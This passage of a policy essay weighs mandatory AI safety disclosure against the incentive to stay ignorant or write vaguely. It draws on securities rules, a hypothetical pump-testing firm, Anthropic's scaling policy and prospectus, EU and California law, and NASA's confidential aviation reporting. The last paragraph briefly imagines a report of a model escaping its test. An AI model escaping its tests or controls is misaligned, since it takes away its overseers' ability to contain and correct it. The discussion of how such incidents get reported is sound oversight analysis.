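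Selective disclosure also becomes harder. Under Regulation FD, a listed American company that deliberately gives material information to analysts or investors must publish it at the same time. Larkfield could still tell pump manufacturers about their faults in confidence, because the rule mainly covers disclosure to people who trade shares or advise on them. But it could not give a fund manager a private preview of the model. An engineer at Larkfield who sold a manufacturer's shares before the announcement could be committing insider trading.

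### Whether mandatory disclosure backfires

Critics of mandatory disclosure argue that a company will look less closely if it has to report whatever it finds. Suppose pump tests cost Larkfield $1 million and have a 30% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise cost the company $20 million. Without a duty to report, testing is worth an expected $5 million (0.3 × $20 million − $1 million). If reporting a fault costs $5 million in lost sales, testing is still worth $3.5 million. But if reporting costs more than about $16.7 million, Larkfield saves money by not testing. Patients may still be much better off if it tests, because the company's losses don't fully reflect the harm to them.

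Some evidence suggests that badly designed requirements can make testing worse. In 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its required comprehensive assessments from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the 2026 rewrite, also welcomed the removal of old requirements that seemed to be distorting the company's safety work. But both complaints concern fixed procedures in a voluntary policy, and neither is evidence that publishing the results caused the problem. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it also disclosed that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. Requiring the company to explain how it tested, rather than only to test on schedule, would expose such gaps.

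A law can also discourage developers from remaining ignorant of risks. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and assess their risks, so a company cannot avoid reporting a risk by choosing not to look for it. California's approach is looser. Developers must regularly send officials summaries of whatever assessments they have made of the risks from internal use. They must also explain in a published framework how they assess those risks, but they decide how demanding the framework is.

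There is more direct evidence for the fear of vague writing. Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, but Mowshowitz complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and makes the company sound as ordinary as possible. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes Anthropic's release decisions as judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough, with no guarantee that the safeguards will be adequate.

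The State of AI, a publication that covers the industry, gives the prospectus more weight than Anthropic's earlier public warnings because the company is legally liable for what the prospectus says. The amendments partly support this view. Over successive versions of the filing, Anthropic made its statements about its past more specific but added no numbers to its statements about the future. Liability seems to be more effective at getting a company to admit what has already happened than at getting it to publish a useful forecast.

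Lawmakers can reduce the incentive to be vague by punishing false statements but not honest mistakes. California doesn't punish developers for statements about risk that they made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. It also keeps incident reports out of public records requests, so a developer can describe a failure to officials without revealing the details to attackers or rivals. But the public then has to trust officials to notice any pattern in the reports.

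Aviation has used a similar bargain since the 1970s. American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. The system works partly because thousands of people send reports, so NASA can remove the names and still learn from them. But only a few companies build frontier models, so an anonymous report of a model escaping its test would often be easy to trace. A protected report to a regulator with technical staff would probably suit AI better than an anonymous public one, as long as the regulator could also require the company to warn the people in danger.
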